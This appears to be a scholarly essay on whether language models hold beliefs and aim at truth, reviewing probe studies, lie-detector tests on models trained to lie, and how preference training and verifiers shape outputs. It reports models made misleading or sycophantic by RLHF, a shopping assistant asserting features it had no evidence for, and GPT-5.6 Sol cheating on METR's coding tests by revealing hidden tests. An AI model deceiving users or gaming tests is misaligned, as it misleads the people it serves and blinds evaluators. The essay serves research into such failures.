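Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that no single test is enough and propose four standards for judging whether a representation works like a belief. Each standard can be met by degrees.

- Accuracy: what researchers decode from the representation is mostly true, on subjects where the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the representation respects logic and does not change when someone rephrases a sentence. It also covers combinations of sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
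- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works for cities, numbers and every other subject.
- Use: the model relies on the representation, in the way a belief would be relied on, to determine its output.

They defend accuracy with an argument close to Davidson's, that an interpreter who does not know a speaker's language has to start by assuming the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. They considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training text, which would be fairer to a model trained on text that called Sydney the capital of Australia. They chose accuracy mainly because it is easier to test, and because true beliefs explain a model's success better than merely reasonable ones.

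Uniformity is the most debatable standard. Herrmann and Levinstein justify it on practical grounds, because a decoder that works only on statements about cities cannot reveal what a model believes about anything else. A failure of uniformity would matter less to a deflationist about truth than to a correspondence theorist who requires a single internal state to represent truth.

Researchers have to change a representation to test whether a model uses it. Marks and Tegmark asked models whether statements were true, moved the activations along a candidate truth direction, and examined the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False". They reported that this could make a model treat a false statement as true, or the reverse. Herrmann and Levinstein also want to see an effect on tasks that do not mention truth. If researchers pushed the activations for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards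 falsity, a model that used this representation as a belief might advise someone going out in the rain to take a newspaper instead of an umbrella.

By these standards, Azaria and Mitchell mainly tested accuracy, and Burns and colleagues used a small part of coherence to guide their search. Marks and Tegmark's probes did better, because they transferred between several subjects and there was some evidence of use. But Herrmann and Levinstein note that the direction of truth in that study seemed to differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities, which counts against uniformity and, to some extent, coherence.

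### Statements that a model knows nothing about

A probe that can only label statements true or false must assign one of those labels even when the model has no information about the statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, add a third class, "neither". A statement counts as true for a model if the model's knowledge supports it strongly enough, false if that knowledge supports its negation strongly enough, and neither otherwise. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, "Bissau is in Congo" would count as neither for a model that gave it a probability of 0.3 and its negation 0.7.

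They assembled more than 22,000 affirmative and negated statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Statements in the third class used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

Three existing kinds of probe, trained on true and false statements and applied to the last word fragment, did only moderately well and transferred poorly to other subjects. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave these probes a way to abstain when they did not give exactly one of the two answers, but the probes still often classified the invented statements confidently as true or false. The models also tended to overuse one answer when asked directly. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for instance, answered "false" too often.

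Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's method trains a separate classifier for each of the three classes and combines their scores into three probabilities. It examines the whole sentence but looks for the signal only from the word that makes the statement true or false, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". The method was the most accurate on subjects it had not been trained on. Its directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, which they would be if every statement lay on a single line from false to true.

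These results strengthen the case for accuracy and uniformity, but only for simple relations between two things. The third class is also less convincing than it looks, because a probe might detect only that "Staakess" is an unfamiliar string, not that the model lacks knowledge of it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that their invented statements need further validation. A better test would use real but obscure cities, though it is hard to find out which cities are absent from a model's training data. For the other two classes, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad took the labels from databases of facts, so a false statement about an obscure medicine counted as "false" even if the model represented it as neither true nor false. They themselves criticise earlier work for treating facts about the world as a guide to a model's knowledge.

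Their evidence that the model uses the direction is more careful. They stopped a sentence just before the word that makes it true, as in "The city of Riga is in", and pushed the activations along the "true" direction or against it. They then compared the effect on the correct word, "Latvia", with the effect on a random word or phrase of the same length. Suppose a push along the direction raises the log-probability of "Latvia" by 0.5 and a push against it lowers it by 0.4, a difference of 0.9. If the same pushes change the log-probability of the random word by 0.3 and −0.2, a difference of 0.5, then the effect specific to the correct word is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

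Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad divided this effect by the spread in results that their statistical model did not explain. At the strongest push, the average size was 0.439 for their method and 0.155 for Marks and Tegmark's. An older probe, which had transferred poorly, scored 0.411, so a direction can affect a model's output without being a general representation of truth. The measure also leaves out the sign of the effect, so it shows that the direction affects correct words more than random ones, but not by itself that a push towards "true" makes the correct word more likely.

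### Harder questions and different prompts

If a model had a single representation of truth, that representation should apply to "37 + 15 = 52" as well as to statements about Paris. Poulis and colleagues tested this on four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using facts about cities, counts of cities and sums. The results below are from layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
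|---|---|---|
| Sums with one operation | Simple facts, negated facts and pairs of facts | 0.96 |
| The same, after an instruction to assess correctness | The same | 1.0 |
| Counts over two cities | Counts over five cities | 0.57 |
| Counts over five cities | Counts over five cities | 0.82 |
| Sums with two operations | Sums with three operations | Below 0.65 |

The transfer from sums to geography is impressive because the two kinds of statement share almost no words. It is difficult to explain by topic or wording, and fairly difficult to explain by popularity, since few people have ever written down most of these sums.

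The failures on harder questions are less easy to interpret. A person who hasn't worked out whether (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) is 13 has no belief about it yet, and the same may be true of a model that has only just reached the full stop. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, so we can't tell how often a model got the sum right while the probe failed. The harder statements were also longer, which may have contributed to the failures. The counting result is stronger evidence against uniformity. A probe trained on counts over five cities reached 0.82, so the model's activations contained information about which of these statements were correct, but the direction that worked for counts over two cities was almost useless for finding it. Poulis and colleagues suggest that the model treats a count over two cities as two separate facts and does not count.

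The prompt also affects the direction a probe finds. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the probe they trained on the new activations pointed almost at right angles to the original one. Probes for different instructions, however, were closely aligned with each other. The model may process a statement differently when it is prompted to judge it than when it only reads it, much as a person can read a sentence without considering whether to accept it.

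Earlier work by Stefan Schouten and others, which Poulis and colleagues summarise, found that putting a premise before a statement can change whether a probe classifies the statement as true. Sometimes this change is appropriate. Someone who learns that a museum has moved to Lyon should stop believing it is in Paris. But she should not change her mind if the claim comes from a novel or from a speaker she knows to be lying. A changed classification is therefore evidence against a representation of truth only if the premise gave no good reason for the change. If the classification follows any premise, the probe is probably tracking what is true according to the text.

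### Whose beliefs a probe finds

Role-play makes this problem more acute, because a model can write as a flat-earther while its activations still contain the usual facts about the earth. Von Klinski and colleagues had three models answer about 1,500 questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters who reject basic facts. The characters included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a party member from Orwell's *1984*. They called a claim the model's "default belief" if the model gave it consistently in five attempts as the assistant, and tested whether the probes' outputs matched this belief or the character's.

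Every false answer came with an instruction to play a character, so a probe could do well here by detecting that instruction. The researchers therefore also placed the assistant's true answers after the instruction to play a character, as if the character had given them. Many of the eight probes from earlier work then failed to separate true answers from false ones.

To find out why, von Klinski and colleagues used three tests in which the true answer differed from the one favored by a likely substitute for truth. One was the test with a scoring rule that rewarded wrong answers. Another described a character who privately believed that 7 × 6 = 13 but might not say so. The third asked for answers in square brackets, then gave the wrong answer in square brackets and the right answer in round brackets. Every earlier probe failed at least one test. Some had evidently learned to detect probable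 text or obedience to instructions. A new probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that broke instructions, passed all three.

This is probably the best evidence against the simplest rivals to truth, but it does not rule out that the probe tracks the assistant's own opinion. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question on which the assistant disagreed with the facts. This was sensible, because they wanted to detect statements that contradict what the model has learned. But it means that a probe for "what the assistant would say" would have passed as easily as a probe for truth. The museum guard's labels created the same difficulty. To separate belief from truth, researchers would have to include questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong and check whether the probe matches the assistant's answers or the facts. It is hard to see how a model's activations could track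 the facts on such questions unless some part of the model had the right answer and did not use it.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors on 13 models that he had trained to say the opposite of what they believed. He checked their hidden beliefs by reading the reasoning they wrote before answering and by confirming that the beliefs carried over to new tasks. On 31 other models that were only prompted to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On the models trained to lie, the two detectors that used activations and the one that used answer probabilities were much less accurate. The fourth, which used the written reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in that reasoning. He concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what models believe.

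This result matters because later training stages, such as preference training, also change how a model's beliefs relate to what it says. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the earlier failures on negations and prioritizes how well a probe works on kinds of data it was not trained on.

### Using the truth without aiming at it

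The transfer between sums and geography is good evidence that some models' activations contain information about whether simple statements are correct. The steering experiments are evidence that models sometimes use such information. If researchers found a representation that met all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, it would be reasonable to call it a belief, but this would not show that the model held itself to a standard of truth.

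Herrmann and Levinstein observe that true beliefs would help a model whether it was trying to inform people or to deceive them. If researchers changed what a lying model represented as the capital of Australia, they would disrupt its lie, so the lying model would meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use as well as an honest one does.

Whether a model has a standard of truth depends on how it responds when its own activations mark one of its statements as false. The evidence so far suggests that a model trained only to predict text may respond in the wrong way. In the small networks that Ravfogel and colleagues trained, a signal that the previous statement was false made the network less confident in the correct answer to the next question. A system that treated falsehood as a fault would instead use the signal to correct the previous statement. Researchers could test for this by making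 a model's activations mark one of its earlier claims as false and checking whether it withdraws the claim or goes on to make more false ones.

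## How behaviour changes with the source of the error signal

Researchers can also study what a model tracks by comparing its answers before and after further training against human ratings or a mechanical check. The comparison is informative when a wrong answer can still earn a high rating or pass the check. If training makes such answers more common, the model has probably learned to track the ratings or the check at the expense of the truth.

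### Answers that persuade

Human approval can diverge from correctness even when nobody intends it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on small models with human judges. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual form of preference training.) In one experiment, a model received a passage of about 5,000 word fragments and a question with two possible answers, picked an answer and argued for it. Thirty-five people then had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right.

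Wen and colleagues trained the model against two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other imitated the choices of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. Approval rose by 6.0 points with the first and 9.4 with the second, but correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent with the first reward model and from 46.7 to 70.2 percent with the second.

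With the first reward model, the judges' overall error rate also rose, from 42.9 to 58.5 percent, which is worse than chance. They reported that the trained model quoted the passage selectively, made up evidence, and gave consistent arguments with subtle flaws. The people whose judgements trained that reward model had no time limit, so hasty labelling can't explain this. But the judges had too little time to read the passage properly, so the experiment shows that training made wrong answers more convincing to hurried readers. More careful readers might have caught many of them.

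Wen and colleagues also tested a probe that had almost perfectly identified flawed programs written by a deliberately sabotaged model. It did no better than chance at detecting the misleading outputs here, so a probe that works on planted deception may not work on misleading behaviour produced by ordinary training.

### When the reward favours agreement

A simpler way to win approval is to agree with people. Researchers use "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to affirm a user's belief even when it is false. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts.

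Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training has this effect. They analyse an ideal form of training that pursues reward but penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The result is

new probability = original probability × e^(βr) / Z

where r is the reward model's score for an answer, β is how strongly training pursues reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

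Suppose a user says she thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia. The original model agrees with her 20 percent of the time, and the reward model scores agreement one point higher than correction. With β = 1, the trained model agrees 40 percent of the time, and with β = 2, 65 percent. If the reward model had scored correction one point higher instead, the trained model would agree 8 percent of the time at β = 1. The result also depends on how often the original model agreed. If it had agreed only once in a thousand times, the trained model would agree less than 1 percent of the time even at β = 2 with agreement scored one point higher.

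The same training can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the reward model's scores, which are learned from raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues show that, with gentle training and a reward model that fits those choices well, whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on the average log-odds that raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one. This average can favour correction even when raters choose agreement more often. Suppose there is one way to agree and ten equally likely ways to correct the user. Raters choose agreement 60 percent of the time against each of nine corrections, but only 1 percent of the time against the tenth, which is especially clear. They choose agreement in 54 percent of all comparisons, yet the average log-odds are −0.09, so correction gets the higher average score.

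Shapira and colleagues collected factual questions and added either a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts.

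These reward models favoured correction on most prompts, so ratings evidently carry a good deal of information about accuracy. But they also reflect other things, such as a rater's sense that agreement is more supportive, or a mistake she shares with the user and sincerely believes. Telling raters to judge only accuracy, as in Coelho Mollo and Millière's example, would reduce the first influence but not the second.

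### Whether such systems are indifferent to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from what he called bullshit, which is speech produced without regard for whether it is true. A liar, unlike a bullshitter, has to keep track of the truth to avoid it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that the term fits language models better than "hallucination" does. They distinguish hard bullshit, which involves an attempt to deceive the audience about what the speaker is doing, from soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. They claim that a language model's output is at least soft bullshit.

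Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure indifference of this kind. They had a language model act as a shopping assistant for customers who could see only the prices of three products. In each scenario the customer wanted a particular feature, and the researchers controlled what the assistant knew about whether the cheapest product had it. Here is how often Llama-3-8b, a model with 8 billion parameters, claimed that the feature was there:

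| What the assistant knew | Before preference training | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three conditions were equally common. Before training, the assistant had supporting information for 73 percent of its claims that a product had the feature. After training, it had supporting information for 39 percent of them, while the share of answers that got the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80 percent.

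Liang and colleagues also wanted to know whether the model had lost track of the facts or had stopped reporting them. They put the same question to it in multiple-choice form and took the probability of its answer as its belief, p. Their Bullshit Index is

1 − |correlation between p and the claim|

where the claim counts as 1 if the model asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. Suppose a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, the correlation is 1 and the index is 0. If it also asserts the third, the correlation falls to 0.58 and the index rises to 0.42. A consistent liar, who denies the first two and asserts the others, has a correlation of −1 and so also gets an index of 0, as Frankfurt's distinction requires.

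The index rose by 0.285 after preference training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly become less committed to reporting the truth, but not much more confused about it. This reading is reasonable, but their measure of belief is only another kind of answer from the same model. They also tested small models that they had trained for immediate satisfaction, and used an AI judge to classify the claims. "Indifferent" is a little strong even for the trained model, which still asserted the feature 30 points more often when it was there than when it was missing.

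Critics disagree with Hicks and colleagues for different reasons. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, accepts that a model can bullshit, in the sense of answering a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. But she argues that a model with suitable guardrails need not do this, so whether a particular model bullshits depends on how it works. Liang and colleagues treat models as agents that can have beliefs and aims in an effective sense, so they hold that a model can be more or less indifferent to truth and that training can change how indifferent it is.

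The definition of soft bullshit makes the claim easier to defend but less informative. A pocket calculator has no concern for truth either, yet people don't call its sums bullshit. Hicks and colleagues could therefore be right about every language model, however accurate, because none of them is concerned about anything. Liang and colleagues' index measures whether a model's claims depend on what it represents as true. A model with a perfect score could still lack concern, so a low index would not refute Hicks and colleagues. A high index does not establish their general claim either.

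### What a mechanical check teaches

A model gains nothing from flattery when a mechanical check scores its output. Shapira and colleagues point out that in preference training, a reward for agreement may accurately reflect what raters like. A verifier that rewards a bad program, by contrast, has a mistake in its specification, which engineers can fix without changing anyone's preferences.

But a weak check can have much the same effect as a hurried rater. In a second experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, out of an average of about 34. They chose this reward to imitate people, who wrote only 2.4 simple tests to judge each program. After training, the share of the model's programs that people approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, but correctness again barely improved. Some incorrect programs passed every test that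 people wrote, and the code had become harder to read.

Higher scores on a full set of tests may not be due to the check. Shao and colleagues, who introduced the term "spurious rewards" in a 2025 paper, trained language models on mathematics with rewards that were random or wrong. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports their finding that models such as Qwen2.5-Math still became substantially more accurate.

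This is surprising because a random reward contains no information about mathematics. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a problem, 4 of them correct, and a coin flip determines whether each one earns a reward. On average, 2 correct answers and 6 wrong ones will earn it. The training method compares rewards within the group, and right and wrong answers have the same chance of earning one, so on average the reward does not favour correct answers.

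Later papers offer different explanations. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested random rewards, inverted rewards given only for wrong answers, and rewards for matching a popular wrong answer. It attributes unreliable results of this kind to contamination, meaning the model had already seen test questions in its earlier training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* links certain layers of the network to a switch from reasoning to recall. But it treats any question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, so it assumes part of what it tries to explain.

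*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) examines clipping, which keeps training stable by limiting how far each update can change the probability of an answer. The paper finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy, or how widely it spreads its probability over possible answers, and makes little use of information in the rewards. The experiments used data thought to be new to Qwen2.5-Math. The paper does not present control of entropy as a replacement for real rewards. Its explanation is compatible with the one based on memorisation, since training that narrows a model's answers might also make it more likely to repeat a memorised one.

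The finding shows that researchers need to compare a verifier reward with a random one before they attribute an improvement to the verifier. It does not show that genuine checks are useless. The finding also matters for theories of selected function. If a random reward would have produced the same gain, then the correctness of the answers doesn't explain why training strengthened the states that produced them. Those states therefore did not acquire the function of getting mathematics right from that stage of training, though they might have acquired it earlier.

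### Solving the task or passing the test

A capable model may be able to attack the check itself. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tries to estimate a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's news article *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

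METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. On METR's usual testing software, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had evaluated. In some tasks, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

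METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimated time horizon of 11.3 hours (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting cheating as success raised the estimate above 270 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The 270-hour figure is also extrapolated from results on much shorter tasks.

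The strict figure still reflects considerable ability, and METR judged from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. The wide range shows that there was no single measure of how well the model did the tasks, because passing the tests did not reliably mean doing the work they were supposed to measure.

Training on verifier rewards is a plausible cause of the cheating, but an evaluation of a finished model can't establish that. METR thinks the prompts and the wording of the tasks also affect how much a model cheats. The evaluation was not fully independent, because OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review.

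### Paying for honest confidence

Under all-or-nothing grading a guess costs nothing, so engineers have tried adding a reward for accurate statements of confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models to give an answer together with a probability q that it is right. One version of the reward gives 1 for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score of q. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, and it then comes to

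p − p(1 − p) = p²

This increases with p, so the model does best by finding the most probable answer and stating its probability honestly.

The choice of scoring rule can change which answer the model does best to give. The logarithmic score is also proper, so the model still does best to state q = p for any given answer. But the expected reward is now p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is −0.30 for an answer with a 34.4 percent chance of being right. The model could instead get an expected reward of 0 by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. An honest attempt would have a higher expected reward only if its chance of being right was above about 65 percent.

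The paper tested both versions on a toy task where the model had to predict which of several options would come next. With the logarithmic score, the model soon answered nearly every question with the invalid answer "−1" and a confidence of 0, so it was almost perfectly calibrated but had an accuracy of 0. With the Brier score, it kept making real predictions and was right 34.4 percent of the time, with an average calibration error of 0.02.

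The second model was well calibrated, but its stated confidence hardly distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Its average Brier score was 0.22, only slightly better than the 0.23 that a model would have scored by stating a confidence of 0.344 for every answer. A score of 0.22 may be the best anyone can do on this task if the arms are mostly unpredictable.

Still, a reward of this kind trains the model to report on its own answers, which a pass-or-fail reward does not. If Shea is right that a prediction error can represent the inaccuracy of another state, such a report could also represent the inaccuracy of an answer. But it would concern whether the answer will match the answer key, which may be wrong.

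### Correcting mistakes that arise after training

All these training signals stop when training stops, but the world keeps changing. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, argues that a system's states can refer to things in the world even if the system has no way to detect and repair a new mistake about them. He accepts for the sake of argument that language models' words or states refer, and asks what effect a new discrepancy between an answer and the facts could have on the answer.

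Reynolds applies the question to what he calls an arrangement, which is a model together with the prompts, records, tools, sensors and reviewers active for a given task. Giving a model the ability to run its own code therefore changes the arrangement. An arrangement has corrective control over a subject if it meets five conditions along one connected path. In the examples below, a model says a museum opens at ten, but the museum changed its hours this morning.

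| Condition | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the target | News of the change reaches the arrangement | The search index is a week old |
| Detectability | The arrangement can register the mismatch | It retrieves the new hours, but nothing compares them with the answer |
| Independent checking | The check does not repeat the original mistake | A second model learned the same old hours from the same text |
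| Attribution | The mismatch is specific enough to guide a repair | The check reports only that something in a long reply is wrong |
| Uptake | The arrangement can improve the answer in time | The warning arrives after the visitor has left home |

Two thermometers above the same lamp fail the condition of independent checking. In Reynolds's own example of missing uptake, a monitor correctly warns when a thermometer's readings drift, but the people responsible ignore every warning.

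The conditions explain why inherited correction differs from live correction. Text contains the results of many past corrections, because people checked measurements, withdrew reports and revised textbooks. A model trained on that text can inherit the effects of those corrections, but only if people checked the text against the facts. Propagandists also revise their text repeatedly, but to make it more persuasive, and a model trained on it inherits the effects of those revisions instead. Live correction requires a way for a new discrepancy to change the current answer. A laboratory instrument and a language model might both report that a sample contains 3.2 milligrams of lead. The sentence means the same in both cases, but if the amount were different, only the instrument's report would change.

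A training run with verifier rewards can meet all five conditions while it lasts, if the verifier is adequate. Afterwards, the model inherits the corrections from that run. But as Reynolds notes, a model that learned arithmetic with a checker cannot use that training to tell whether a figure it produces today is right. When a user points out a mistake in conversation and the model revises its answer, the correction normally lasts only until the conversation ends, unless a stored record carries it into later ones.

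Reynolds predicts that each addition to a model will help only with tasks that need what it supplies:

- Retrieval, which places documents from a search into the prompt, should help with recent or well-documented facts, but not where someone has to make a new observation.
- Tools such as calculators and code interpreters should help when the model calls the right one and uses the result, and most of all when test results guide a revision. They should also introduce new errors, such as treating a passed test as proof that a program works.
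- Images should help a model recognise objects, but give no general improvement in precise measurement.

Reynolds suggests a test with two groups of medical questions. One group would ask for recommendations that appear in guidelines, and the other would depend on a current measurement of one patient. Adding retrieval should mainly help with the first group, and adding a measuring tool should mainly help with the second. Reynolds admits that a simpler theory predicts the same pattern, because each addition supplies the information that its group of questions needs.

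Comparing checkers would be more revealing. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and two checkers each get 10 wrong. The first checker comes from the same family as the model, and all 10 of its mistakes repeat the model's wrong answers, so it catches only 10 of the model's 20 errors. The second checker's mistakes are spread evenly over all 100 questions, so it repeats at most 2 of the model's errors and catches at least 18. It also wrongly challenges 8 correct answers, which is why Reynolds counts harmful interventions as well as repairs. If the two checkers have the same information and the same accuracy, a theory based only on that information predicts no difference in their value.

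Nobody has yet run these tests, and the paper is a single-author preprint. Its simulations use invented data to check the proposed method of analysis, so they provide no evidence about real models. But the main distinction does not depend on the predictions. A model that has finished training and receives no new information cannot respond to a change in the world, whatever its words refer to.

Reynolds's account also describes sycophancy more exactly. Preference training can correct a model very effectively toward what raters approve of, which is a fact about people. A sycophantic model may therefore track its target accurately, although users judge its statements by a different standard. Reynolds disagrees with Hicks and colleagues and says that such a system lacks a way for the facts to affect its answers, which a better attitude would not provide.

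### Tracking a target and having a norm

Powers's test for what a thermostat controls also works on language models. Researchers separate two things that normally go together, such as a customer's satisfaction and the truth about a product, or a passed test and a working program, and see which one the model's output follows. The experiments on ratings and the METR evaluation both did this, and found models that often followed the customer's satisfaction or the passed test instead of the truth or a working program.

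Following the truth in every such case would be good evidence that a model tracked the truth, but it wouldn't show that the model treated falsehood as a fault. Corrective control doesn't show this either, because Reynolds's five conditions describe what a discrepancy can cause. A system could meet all five with a sensor, a comparison and a rule for replacing one number with another.

A model that stops exploiting tests may have come to treat a program that doesn't work as a failure, or it may have learned which exploits people notice. An evaluator who sees only the submitted programs couldn't tell which had happened until the model found an exploit that nobody was looking for. METR found it fairly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. It said it might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much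 less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.
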